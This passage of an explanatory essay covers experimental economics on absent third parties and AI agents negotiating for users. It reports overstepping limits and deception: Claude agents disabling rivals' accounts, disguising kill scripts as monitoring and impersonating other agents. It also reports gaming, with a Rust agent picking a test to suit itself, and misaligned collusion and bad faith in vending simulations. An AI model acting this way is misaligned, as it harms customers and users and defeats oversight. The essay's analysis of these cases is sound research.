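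The prize tested two theories that explain refusals by a dislike of unequal outcomes. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's version, a person subtracts from her own money a penalty for every dollar by which others are ahead of her. With two other players, the penalty is half of α per dollar, where α measures how much she minds. Suppose the proposer offers to keep $9 and give the others $3 each:

- If the responder accepts, she has $3 and trails the proposer by $6, so the offer is worth 3 − 3α to her.
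- If she refuses and the prize is $3, she trails the silent player by $3, which is worth −1.5α. She prefers this if α is above 2.
- If she refuses and the prize is $12, she trails the silent player by $12, which is worth −6α. Accepting is better for any α.

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels's theory makes a stronger prediction. It assumes that people compare their share of the total with an equal share. A refusal without a prize leaves everybody with nothing, which counts as equal, but a refusal with even a $1 prize leaves the responder with 0% of the total. Any prize should therefore end refusals.

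Neither prediction held. Responders refused 21% of offers when there was no prize, 15% when the prize was $1, 18% when it was $3 and 22% when it was $12. Their own share mattered far more. They refused 80% of offers below $2.50 and 12% of offers at or above that amount.

Kagel and Wolfe then ran a session in which everyone started with $15 and the silent player lost $10 if the responder refused. Responders refused 14% of the time, which was not significantly different from the earlier sessions after allowing for the size of the offers. Only 14 people acted as responders, making 140 decisions, so the session could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that harm to the silent player did not stop most responders who were angry enough to refuse.

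In the $12 session, the silent player's disagreement point was far better than the $4 or so that a typical offer would have given her. In an ordinary negotiation she would have rejected such an offer. Here the deal did not need her consent, so her disagreement point gave her no bargaining power, and proposers kept about as much for themselves as in the other sessions.

The researchers suggest two explanations. Responders may compare themselves only with the proposer and ignore the third player, or they may refuse in order to punish a deliberately low offer, regardless of the effect on others. Either way, the silent player gains or loses from a dispute between the other two. Customers who depend on a contract between two firms are in the same position when the firms disagree. If both firms use AI agents that refuse unfair offers, the agents may protect their users well and still leave those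 customers without a supplier.

### A pool that the next group inherits

Kagel and Wolfe's silent player could at least collect her money at the end of the session, but people who come later may find nothing left. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) built a game around this problem in *Cooperating with the future*. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 altogether, the pool refills to 100 for the next five players. If they take more, all later groups get nothing.

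Each player earns most by taking 20, and the next group cannot reward or punish anyone for it. The outcome is Pareto efficient for the five players, at least in money, when they all take 20, but not when they all take 10, since each could have had 20. If a second group follows, however, the two groups earn more in total when the first takes less. If the first group takes 50 and the second takes 100, they earn 150 together, while a first group that empties the pool earns 100 and leaves nothing.

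When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool. Hauser and colleagues attribute this to a minority who took far more than the pool could sustain. For example, if four players take 10 each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is lost.

The researchers then let the players vote. Each of the five named an amount, and everyone received the median, or middle, amount. If the votes are 10, 10, 10, 20 and 20, everyone gets 10, the total is 50 and the pool refills. Under this rule, groups consistently sustained the pool. According to the paper, this was because the vote allowed a majority willing to take less to restrain the others, and because it reassured people who would hold back only if others did too.

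The vote worked only when it bound all five players. If two players are not bound and take 20 each, the other three must take no more than 10 in total for the pool to survive. A pact that covers only most of the firms using a shared resource can fail in the same way.

The result of a binding vote also depends on what the voters want. If three of the five want to take 20, the median is 20 and the group empties the pool. The next group did well in this experiment because most voters were already willing to leave something behind.

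### One negotiator who speaks for the next group

Another remedy is to bring the next group's interests into the discussion. The Future Design Research Center in Japan traces the idea to a dinner in Massachusetts in 2012. One guest objected that a researcher's scheme for solving social dilemmas left out future people, and another described how the Iroquois imagine themselves seven generations ahead when they make important decisions.

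In *Negotiating with the Future* (Kamijo and colleagues, 2017), groups of three talked and then chose between two options, one of which paid them more but left less for later groups. For example, suppose a group can take 36 or 27, and taking 36 lowers both amounts by 9 for the next group. If four groups in a row take the larger sum, they receive 36, 27, 18 and 9, or 90 in all, whereas if they all take the smaller sum, they receive 27 each, or 108 in all. Every group except the last helps later groups by taking less, but gets nothing in return.

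Groups of three players made the sustainable choice 28% of the time when no one represented the future, and 60% of the time when one player had the task of speaking for an imaginary future generation.

Kamijo's groups, like the voters, decided together, so a single greedy member could not take more than the rest had agreed to. They still usually chose the larger sum. The games had different stakes and players, and Kamijo's groups talked while the others voted online, so the comparison is loose. But the result fits the view that a joint decision protects later people only if the group already gives them some weight.

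The increase to 60% has at least two possible causes. The speaker may have raised considerations that the other two had overlooked, or everyone may have inferred from the role which answer the experimenters hoped for, a common worry in laboratory studies. A firm or government that appointed such a speaker would send a similar signal, so the second effect could persist outside the laboratory, though it might fade once the role became routine. Even with the speaker present, 40% of choices left later groups worse off. The actual next group had no part in the talks, and whether people who do not yet exist can have a claim to take part is a philosophical question.

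### Buyers who pay to spare an outsider

In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), Bartling, Weber and Yao found more concern for outsiders than the ultimatum games would suggest. In their laboratory market, firms could use a cheap production method that took money from a third party with no role in the trade, or pay more for a method that reduced the harm.

In Switzerland, many buyers and firms persistently chose the more expensive method, and the less harmful products sold at a higher price. Suppose the harmless version costs 10 more and spares the third party a loss of 30. A buyer will pay the extra 10 if she would give up at least a third of a unit to save a stranger one unit. Buyers who care less choose the cheap version, so both can sell in the same market.

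Concern for outsiders generally held up when the researchers increased competition among sellers or limited what buyers knew. It varied much more between societies. Harmful production was significantly more common in China than in Switzerland in the same market, although outside the market people in both countries showed similar concern for others. In both countries, buyers in the market showed less concern than people who faced a comparable choice on their own.

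A later experiment by Bartling, Valero and Weber varied how much money the buyers had. When buyers' incomes rose, so did the share of socially responsible purchases. Buyers thus treated sparing a stranger like other things that people buy more of as they get richer, which leaves outsiders worse off when buyers are poor.

Buyers may have protected third parties when responders did not because buyers had a more direct way to do it. A responder in Güth and van Damme's game could only accept the offer or veto it, and a veto would have cost both him and the silent player their shares. A buyer could spare the third party by choosing another product at a known extra cost. People may act on their concern for outsiders when they have such an option, but not when they can only accept or reject a deal. An AI agent that searches only for the lowest price would take this option away from a user who might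 have paid for it.

### What small stakes and student players can show

These experiments are good at isolating the effect of one rule because researchers can change what the responder sees, whether a vote binds everyone, or whether somebody represents future groups, and keep the rest of the game the same. If behaviour then changes, the rule is the likely cause. This design supports the claim that a binding vote helps more than separate decisions, at least among people like the participants.

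The size of the effects is a weaker guide to behavior outside the laboratory. A buyer who pays a little extra to spare a stranger may not do so when the extra cost is her firm's profit for the year, so the Swiss results may overstate how many traders would protect an outsider when it costs a lot. Small stakes also make neglect easier to excuse. A student who goes home with a few points fewer has lost almost nothing, so the 5 or 10 points given to the silent player don't show that the same students would have let her drink polluted water.

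The choice of players also matters. Most of Güth and van Damme's players were economics students, and the economics magazine Evonomics describes Hauser's as short-term workers hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The difference between Switzerland and China suggests that either group's percentages may not hold for people in general.

The games probably make outsiders look better protected than they are, for two reasons. The players usually knew that an outsider existed and how much a choice would cost her, whereas negotiators outside the laboratory may not know whom their deal will harm or by how much. The players also bargained with their own money. A manager who bargains for shareholders, or an AI agent that bargains for a user, has a duty to them and may be less willing, or less free, to spend their money on a stranger.

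### Language models in similar games

Researchers do not seem to have used language models, which underlie most current AI agents, to rerun the game with a silent player or the one in which a pool passes to the next group. They have studied simpler games. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had various models play the ordinary ultimatum game as both proposer and responder, and varied the stakes and whether the opponent was a human or an AI. That game has no third player who could bear the cost.

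The broader comparison in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that models would treat a silent player as people do. Human proposers offer an average of 40% in the ultimatum game, and only one of twelve models matched that figure. The study also used a public goods game, in which players decide each round how much to put into a fund that benefits everyone. People typically give less as the rounds go by. Of the eleven models with complete results, seven gave more by the end than at the start, three gave the same and one gave less. Contributions from a simple program designed to contribute when others do fell from 48% of its money to 7%, much as people's do.

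A common-fund game cannot show whether models would hold back for the sake of someone outside the group, because the fund pays back the players who contribute to it. Models that keep contributing may therefore look like kinder negotiators than people even if they would not hold back for an outsider. AI sellers that cooperated just as steadily to keep prices high would do so at their customers' expense.

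A fishing game comes closer to the problem of the next group. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), language models share a stock of fish for twelve simulated months and lose it if they catch too much. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and every Llama and Qwen model tested ran out of fish within one or two months, typically after taking more than 70% of the stock in the first harvest. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 lasted all twelve months. The Llama-2 models and Qwen-2.5-7B did no better when each agent was told to consider what would happen if the others took as much as it did. All of these models are far behind the strongest ones of 2026, so the failures are weak evidence about current systems.

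The successes are also weak evidence of concern for others. The agents that overfish are the ones that go without fish later, so restraint requires only that they plan ahead. In Hauser's game, by contrast, the players who take too much have already been paid when the pool runs out. In the fishing game, researchers could separate planning from concern for others by telling the agents that a different group will take over the lake after the last month and counting the fish they leave.

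## AI sellers that agree on prices

A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to keep prices high instead of competing. Suppose several sellers offer the same good, each unit costs them 2 to make, and buyers purchase 10 − P units at price P. If the sellers compete, the price falls to 2 and buyers purchase 8 units. They would have paid between 2 and 10 for each of these units, so their total gain is 8 × 8 ÷ 2 = 32, while the sellers make no profit. If the sellers agree to charge 6, they sell 4 units and make a profit of 4 on each.

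| | Price of 2 | Price of 6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 0 | 16 | +16 |
| Buyers | 32 | 8 | −24 |
| Total value | 32 | 24 | −8 |

The price of 6 is Pareto efficient for the sellers, because their joint profit, (P − 2) × (10 − P), is highest there. At 5 or 7 they would earn 15. The buyers, who are absent parties, lose 24, and 16 of that goes to the sellers. The other 8 goes to nobody, because people who value the good at more than 2 but less than 6 now go without it.

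On Coase's argument, the buyers should pay the sellers to stop fixing prices. Any payment between 16 and 24 leaves both sides better off. With a payment of 20, the sellers have 20 instead of 16 and the buyers have 12 instead of 8. But each buyer would rather let the others pay, because she gets the low price whether or not she contributes. Even if AI agents made buyers easier to organise, that temptation would remain. A payment would also encourage more cartels, just as the bystanders' payment to the two firms encouraged threats. This is a good reason to forbid cartels instead of leaving buyers to pay them off.

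### What holds a cartel together

Each seller's incentive to undercut the other also gives buyers some protection. Suppose two sellers charge 6 and earn 8 each. If one drops its price to 5.99, it takes every customer and earns almost 16. The other can respond by cutting its price to 2 from the next round on, and then neither earns anything.

Whether cheating is profitable depends on how much a seller values later rounds. Let δ be the value to a seller today of 1 earned in the next round. Keeping the agreement is worth 8 + 8δ + 8δ² + ..., or 8 ÷ (1 − δ). Cheating is worth nearly 16, so the agreement holds if δ is at least 1/2. With n sellers, each earns 16 ÷ n by cooperating but could still take nearly all of the 16 by cheating, so δ must be at least 1 − 1/n, which is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight.

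Economists expect cartels to be harder to sustain when there are more sellers. Pricing software makes them easier to sustain. If sellers' programs check rivals' prices every few minutes, a seller that undercuts the agreed price gains only a few minutes of extra sales before the others respond.

Sellers can keep the price at 6 without talking or agreeing on it, if they watch one another's prices and expect retaliation. Economists call this tacit collusion.

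### Language models in pricing games

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which AI agents colluded both with and without direct channels of communication. Three to eight agents set prices for goods that cost each of them the same, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One agent remarked in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

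Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats price agreement among AI sellers as a failure caused by conformity. Agents that run on the same model tend to act alike in similar situations, so they easily settle on the same price. The same tendency can also destroy cooperation. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. Although the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

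Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found tacit collusion among language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They put GPT-4 agents in a market with two sellers for 300 rounds, told them to maximise long-run profit and gave them no way to communicate. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on seemingly harmless wording in the instructions. The agents' written plans showed concern about price wars.

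In both experiments, the competitors were copies of one model, but real firms may buy their pricing software from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) built markets of four sellers from cheap versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, each set to its lowest level of reasoning. The agents could not communicate. Lee ran each type of market 20 times, with 200 rounds per run.

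Each seller had a cost of 1 per unit. Their goods differed slightly, so even under full competition the price would be 1.33, and each seller would make a profit of about 0.08 per round. The sellers' joint profit is highest at a price of 2.05, which gives each of them 0.20 per round. Under the study's demand formula, buyers lose about 0.66 per round when the price rises from 1.33 to 2.05, while the four sellers together gain about 0.48.

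Lee measures collusion by where the sellers' earnings fall between the competitive level and the cartel level. A score of 0 means they earn what they would under competition, and 1 means they earn as much as a perfect cartel.

| The four sellers | Share of the cartel gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
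| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

GPT's score was negative even though its customers faced high prices. In 14 of its 20 runs the price drifted to about 3, well above the level that would have maximised the sellers' profit. Gemini sellers made a similar mistake in 4 of their 20 runs, when all of them stayed at their opening price of 3.00. Each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, and by the study's formula about 93% of customers bought nothing. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. A lower price would have benefited both sellers and buyers, so the outcome was not efficient even for the sellers.

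Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers. The mixed markets averaged 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40, a difference that chance could easily produce. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the single-model average, and that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Which models took part mattered more. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both cut their prices for about 30 rounds, but after that they matched a rival's new undercut with a price cut of their own only about one time in five. Other sellers could therefore safely charge a few cents less and take more of the customers. DeepSeek earned the most in mixed markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini did the most to keep prices high but earned less than two of its three rivals.

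Collusion also depends on how firms set up their agents. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) observes that the experiments that found high prices gave the agents long histories and showed them rivals' prices, and that other setups can reduce or break the collusion.

### Cartels among vending machines

In these games, sellers do little more than set a price. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, uses a more detailed simulation called Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. The agents buy stock, set prices, answer complaints and can write to one another. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option.

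In February 2026, Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel in the Arena and that the price of bottled water rose to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one run it agreed to a cartel and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they did not return to the agreed prices, the kind of threat that the simple model relies on.

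The table summarizes three later series of games, based on reports from Andon Labs and the press. Fable and Opus are Claude models, the GPT models are from OpenAI, Kimi is from Moonshot AI, and Grok is from xAI.

| Series (2026) | Competitors | Games | Part in cartels |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Fable 5 started all of them, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and GPT-5.5 never did |
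| July | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 started or joined cartels in all six games, and the other two also took part |
| September | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | None of the three colluded |

The June figures come from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which also compares the two Claude models in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in ten, so this is at most weak evidence that they differ. Fable 5 finished the Arena series behind both competitors, even though it started cartels.

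GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the best-known cartel of the July series. All three agents were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks. According to a TechCrunch passage that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol suggested that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within a couple of days. As soon as the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Inc. Russia adds that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight and that Opus 5 matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded that it fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement, which Sol had broken first.

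Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a change in September, when Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. It treated rivals better, but it still lied to suppliers and refused customers refunds.

Andon Labs also runs a single-player test, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent has nobody to collude with. Its scores are easy to confuse with the Arena's. On the single-player leaderboard, Opus 5 averaged $11,182 and GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619, but Sol won the July Arena series. The single-player average then fell to $9,235 for Opus 5.5. Refusing to join cartels cannot explain that drop, because the test has no competitors. In the September Arena games, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. These figures are not comparable with July's because the competitors were different.

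### Broken promises that help customers

Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals in the July series, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Breaking a promise is a fault in most negotiations, but customers may gain when sellers break a promise to keep prices high.

How much buyers gain from a price cut depends on what the other sellers do next. In the market at the start of this section, a cut from 6 to 5.99 gains buyers only about 0.04, but if it sets off a price war that ends at 4, they gain 10. Sol's first cut saved customers one cent a bottle. Opus 5 then matched it, so the agreement had in practice moved from $2.15 to $2.14, and both sellers still charged 64 cents more per bottle than they had paid.

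Customers probably gained more from another betrayal. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, reports that Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, during which both of Kimi K3's competitors undercut it. The owner of Kimi K3's machine would have lost out because the agent had kept to the agreement.

A reputation for keeping promises can make an AI agent a better partner in a cartel. Developers who train agents to honour agreements would help customers more if they also trained them to refuse to fix prices, which Opus 5.5's behaviour shows is possible. Refusing is better for customers than joining a cartel and then cheating, because an agent that cheats has usually helped to raise prices before it lowers them.

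Many models will take an advantage at the expense of outsiders. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026), ten of twelve models accepted two secret advantages over their fellow players at least 98% of the time, even though the offers described the advantages as unfair. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When the same offers used neutral wording, those two accepted between 49% and 100% of the time.

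### Does the instruction to make money explain the results?

A sceptic could say that these experiments show little more than obedience. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit, gave them no reason to care about customers and let them collude without penalty. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's safety reports, describes a version of the Arena's instructions that went further and threatened less profitable agents with shutdown.

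An explicit instruction to maximise their results clearly matters for some models. Without it, GPT-4.1 accepted one of Zeng and Rudzicz's secret advantages only 14% of the time, down from 100%, though it still always accepted the other. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell from 100% to 24% for one and 68% for the other. The other ten models responded much as before, with eight always accepting and two always refusing.

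Telling agents to seek profit does not make collusion inevitable either. Lee gave every model the same prompt, which did not mention coordination, and the results ranged from near-perfect cartels to prices close to the competitive level. In the Arena, GPT-5.5 turned down every invitation in the June series and Opus 5.5 rejected collusion in September, although both were trying to make money. Firms use pricing software to raise profits, so an experiment that gives agents this aim resembles how many sellers would use them.

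The objection that the agents know they are in a simulation is harder to dismiss. Fable 5 wrote that fixing prices was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs thinks that models excuse such behaviour partly because they know that nobody real is harmed. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, argued in July that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but that nobody has established that current models do.

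His reply is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the same models would collude when running a real business. Good behaviour in a test is also uncertain evidence, since an agent that suspects a test may refuse to join a cartel because it expects someone to be watching. Andon Labs noticed that Opus 4.8 seemed worried about punishment when it declined to collude, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave ethical reasons.

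If fear of punishment deters collusion, these simulations, which lack it, are a poor guide to markets where regulators can fine firms. The Arena's management answered every complaint with the same automatic message and never intervened. A 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which Lee summarises, compared two ways to discourage collusion between pairs of language models. An instruction that forbade collusion did not reduce it, but an outside mechanism that enforced the ban did. TechRepublic recommends that firms tell their agents not to coordinate prices, but on this evidence that instruction would need outside enforcement.

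### Pricing software in fuel and housing

Field evidence comes from real customers rather than simulated ones, but it concerns older kinds of software. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing programs became widely available around 2017. Lee reports that they found that in places with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had.

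If the software only helped a station respond better to changes in demand, a station should have gained from adopting it alone. Stations that adopted alone did not gain, which fits weaker competition better. The timing also fits, since margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, long enough for the programs to learn that price cuts are unprofitable. The study's weak point is that the stations did not announce when they adopted the software, so Assad and her colleagues had to infer the dates from sudden changes in how often and how fast each station changed its prices.

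Software can also raise prices without anything like an agreement. Brown and MacKay (2023) found that prices rise for all sellers when only some have faster pricing technology. A slower seller has less reason to cut its price if it knows that a faster rival will undercut it within the hour.

Rental housing raises a different problem because competing landlords often use the same pricing program. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. Landlords who used pricing software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in slumps than other landlords in the same market, as one would expect with a good pricing tool. But where more buildings used the software, rents were higher, even in buildings that did not use it. The White House estimated in December 2024 that tenants in buildings with such software paid an average of $70 a month more because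 of it. That estimate depends on a model of what rents would have been under competition, and the federal government was then suing the software's main supplier.

That supplier was RealPage. The Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024, alleging that its software used landlords' confidential lease data to recommend rents to their competitors. In a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data to calculate recommendations, and to train its software on such data only once it is at least a year old. It did not admit wrongdoing. The tenants were not party to the landlords' contracts with RealPage, and here too a public agency acted for people who could not have organised a case of this size on their own.

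### When the law can reach an algorithm

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans cartels by prohibiting agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn price-fixing between competitors without weighing its possible benefits, although they must weigh the possible benefits of patent settlements like those in *Actavis*. Using software to carry out the agreement is no defence. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers. They had used pricing algorithms to carry out their agreement.

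Human managers who agreed on the $2.15 floor would have broken the law even though one of them cheated immediately, because the offence is the agreement itself. It is less clear how a court would treat a floor that two AI agents agreed on without their users' knowledge. A firm would be unlikely to escape liability just because its agent did the negotiating, but a criminal conviction normally requires proof that somebody intended to take part.

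Tacit collusion is a much larger gap. In *Brooke Group* (1993) the Supreme Court called it "not in itself unlawful". If two firms' agents fix a price of 6 through a private channel, the buyers lose 24 and the firms may have broken the law. If the agents reach 6 by matching each other's public prices, as Anthropic's agents did after the researchers removed the channel, the buyers lose the same amount but the firms probably have not broken the law.

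Legal scholars have long disagreed about this gap. Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a seller in a small market cannot help taking its rivals' prices into account, so a court that banned the practice would be ordering firms to behave irrationally. Richard Posner replied a few years later that firms choose to keep their prices high, so the law could treat tacit collusion as a form of agreement. Algorithms weaken Turner's argument because a court can order a firm to remove the part of a program that punishes price cuts, while it cannot order a manager to forget what her rival charges. Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law prohibit pricing algorithms with such features, which investigators could look for by testing the program. This would be harder with a language model, since its response to a rival's price cut is not written in any line of code.

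Shared software falls between the two cases. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, over pricing software that several Las Vegas hotels had licensed. The plaintiffs no longer claimed on appeal that the hotels had agreed with one another, and the software did not pass one hotel's confidential data to another. Some states have gone further. Since December 2025, New York has barred landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids coercing a firm into adopting the algorithm's recommended price.

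European Union law covers somewhat more. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans both agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate to avoid the risks of competition without reaching a full agreement. In the *Eturas* case (2016), the operator of an online booking system used by Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a message about a cap on discounts and built the cap into the system. The Court of Justice ruled that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they had distanced themselves, for example by objecting publicly or reporting it to the authorities. An AI agent that reads a rival's proposal for a price floor and then raises its prices could expose its user to the same presumption.

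The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant under the firm's control, so the firm is liable for what the algorithm does. Fines can reach 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover. But European law lets each firm adapt on its own to its competitors' prices, so firms whose agents only match public prices would probably avoid liability there too.

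Even if the law covered tacit collusion, a regulator would have to decide whom to punish. In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini sellers did the most to keep prices high, while the DeepSeek sellers earned the most by charging slightly less. A fine for raising prices would fall mainly on Gemini's users, and a fine proportional to the extra profit would fall mainly on DeepSeek's.

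## AI agents that bargain while their users are away

A firm may be fined for price-fixing even if its managers never saw what its AI agent agreed to. The firm at least stood to profit from the cartel, but in other cases an agent agrees to a deal that leaves its own user worse off.

When an AI agent can sign a deal for its user without asking her, she is a party to the deal but absent from the bargaining. She is better placed than the silent player in the ultimatum games, because the agent has instructions to look after her interests. But this helps her only if the agent follows those instructions and bargains about as well as the agents it faces.

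### Three agents, one program

The Anthropic report that describes the company's pricing game also includes an experiment on agents with incompatible instructions. Each run used three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. A fourth machine ran the back end of an application, the part its users never see, written in Python. The researchers told each agent to rewrite this program in a different programming language and did not mention the other agents. They let the agents work for four hours and repeated the experiment for a total of 120 runs per model.

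Every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rival programs. Claude Opus 4.8 gave one of these scripts a name that made it look like routine system monitoring. Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone.

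Anthropic sorted the endings into three kinds:

- Force: one agent locked the others out, for example by disabling their accounts or removing their administrator rights.
- Passivity: all but one agent refused to go on.
- Truce: all three agreed on a way to end the conflict, by standing down or by some other means.

Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Claude Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, reached a truce in 98% of its runs, or about 118 of 120.

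In some of those runs, a Mythos 5 agent locked the others out, later reversed this and then made a truce. Anthropic observes that its Mythos models often used force before they settled, and that greater skill at carrying out tasks can lead a model to use force sooner.

### Who decides when the agents make peace

In many truces, the agents returned the decision to humans. They apologised in shared files or in notes attached to their code changes, and one Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not. The agents also removed their sabotage, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to intervene, so the users could find out that their requests clashed and choose between them.

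In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the matter without asking anyone, by proposing and running a contest to see which language performed best. In the example Anthropic describes, the Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed the program over to the Rust agent and abandoned their users' instructions.

In its written reasoning, the Rust agent noted that Rust would probably come out ahead in a performance test, looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It also called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". That description has some basis, since speed is a common reason to choose Rust.

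There is a good case for the contest. While the agents were sabotaging one another, no user could count on a working program. The program could be in only one language, so at least two of the three users would be disappointed regardless. A contest that all three agents accepted stopped the sabotage and gave each user some chance of getting their preferred language.

How good the bargain was for each user depends on the test. Suppose each user would gain 10 from having the program in her language and would lose 2 in damage and time from a fight. The table shows what each can expect.

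| | Rust user | Go user | TypeScript user | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight with equal chances | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Contest with equal chances | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Contest that Rust wins 8 times in 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Both contests are Pareto efficient for the three users, and each is worth 6 more in total than the fight. But if the test favours Rust, the Go and TypeScript users can expect less than they would from a fight, so their agents should have refused that test or insisted on a different one. Whoever picks the test largely decides how the users share the gains from avoiding the fight.

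A performance test also ignores how much each user needs her language. If the TypeScript user's team knows no other language and she would gain 30, choosing TypeScript gives the highest total value, however slow it is. The users could also have kept the program in Python, or one of them could have dropped a request that turned out not to matter much, but the agents had no instructions to propose either option.

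Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that agents might not bring up such facts even when they know them. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts that all of them knew favoured the worse option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Agents negotiating a truce could overlook a need that only one of them knew about.

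Anthropic does not report how many truces involved a contest, so the 98% figure does not show how often Mythos 5 left the decision to the users. Those users were imaginary, so nobody could ask them whether they would have accepted the result. The blog post *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed. It also points out that the researchers created the conflict and gave the agents administrator rights. The runs therefore show how such a conflict can unfold but not how often one arises, although Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the design.

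The post recommends controls that the agents cannot rewrite. It would deny administrator rights to the agents doing the work, halt the work when instructions conflict until a person decides, and have someone other than those agents check whether the result is what the user wanted. A coordinator with the power to pick one language before the work began would have prevented this conflict.

Giving users a shared agent might also prevent it. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated four everyday situations in which several people's agents share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had her own agent than when one agent served everybody, and some agents overrode other users' requests. The best remedy depended on the situation. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents share a budget,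 while blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with food orders.

A drawback of sharing an agent is that each user depends on how it weighs her wishes against everyone else's, and she may not do better even when the group does.

### A market without sign-off

Unlike the coding agents, the agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had real users, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled in the company's chat channels, and closed deals without checking with anyone.

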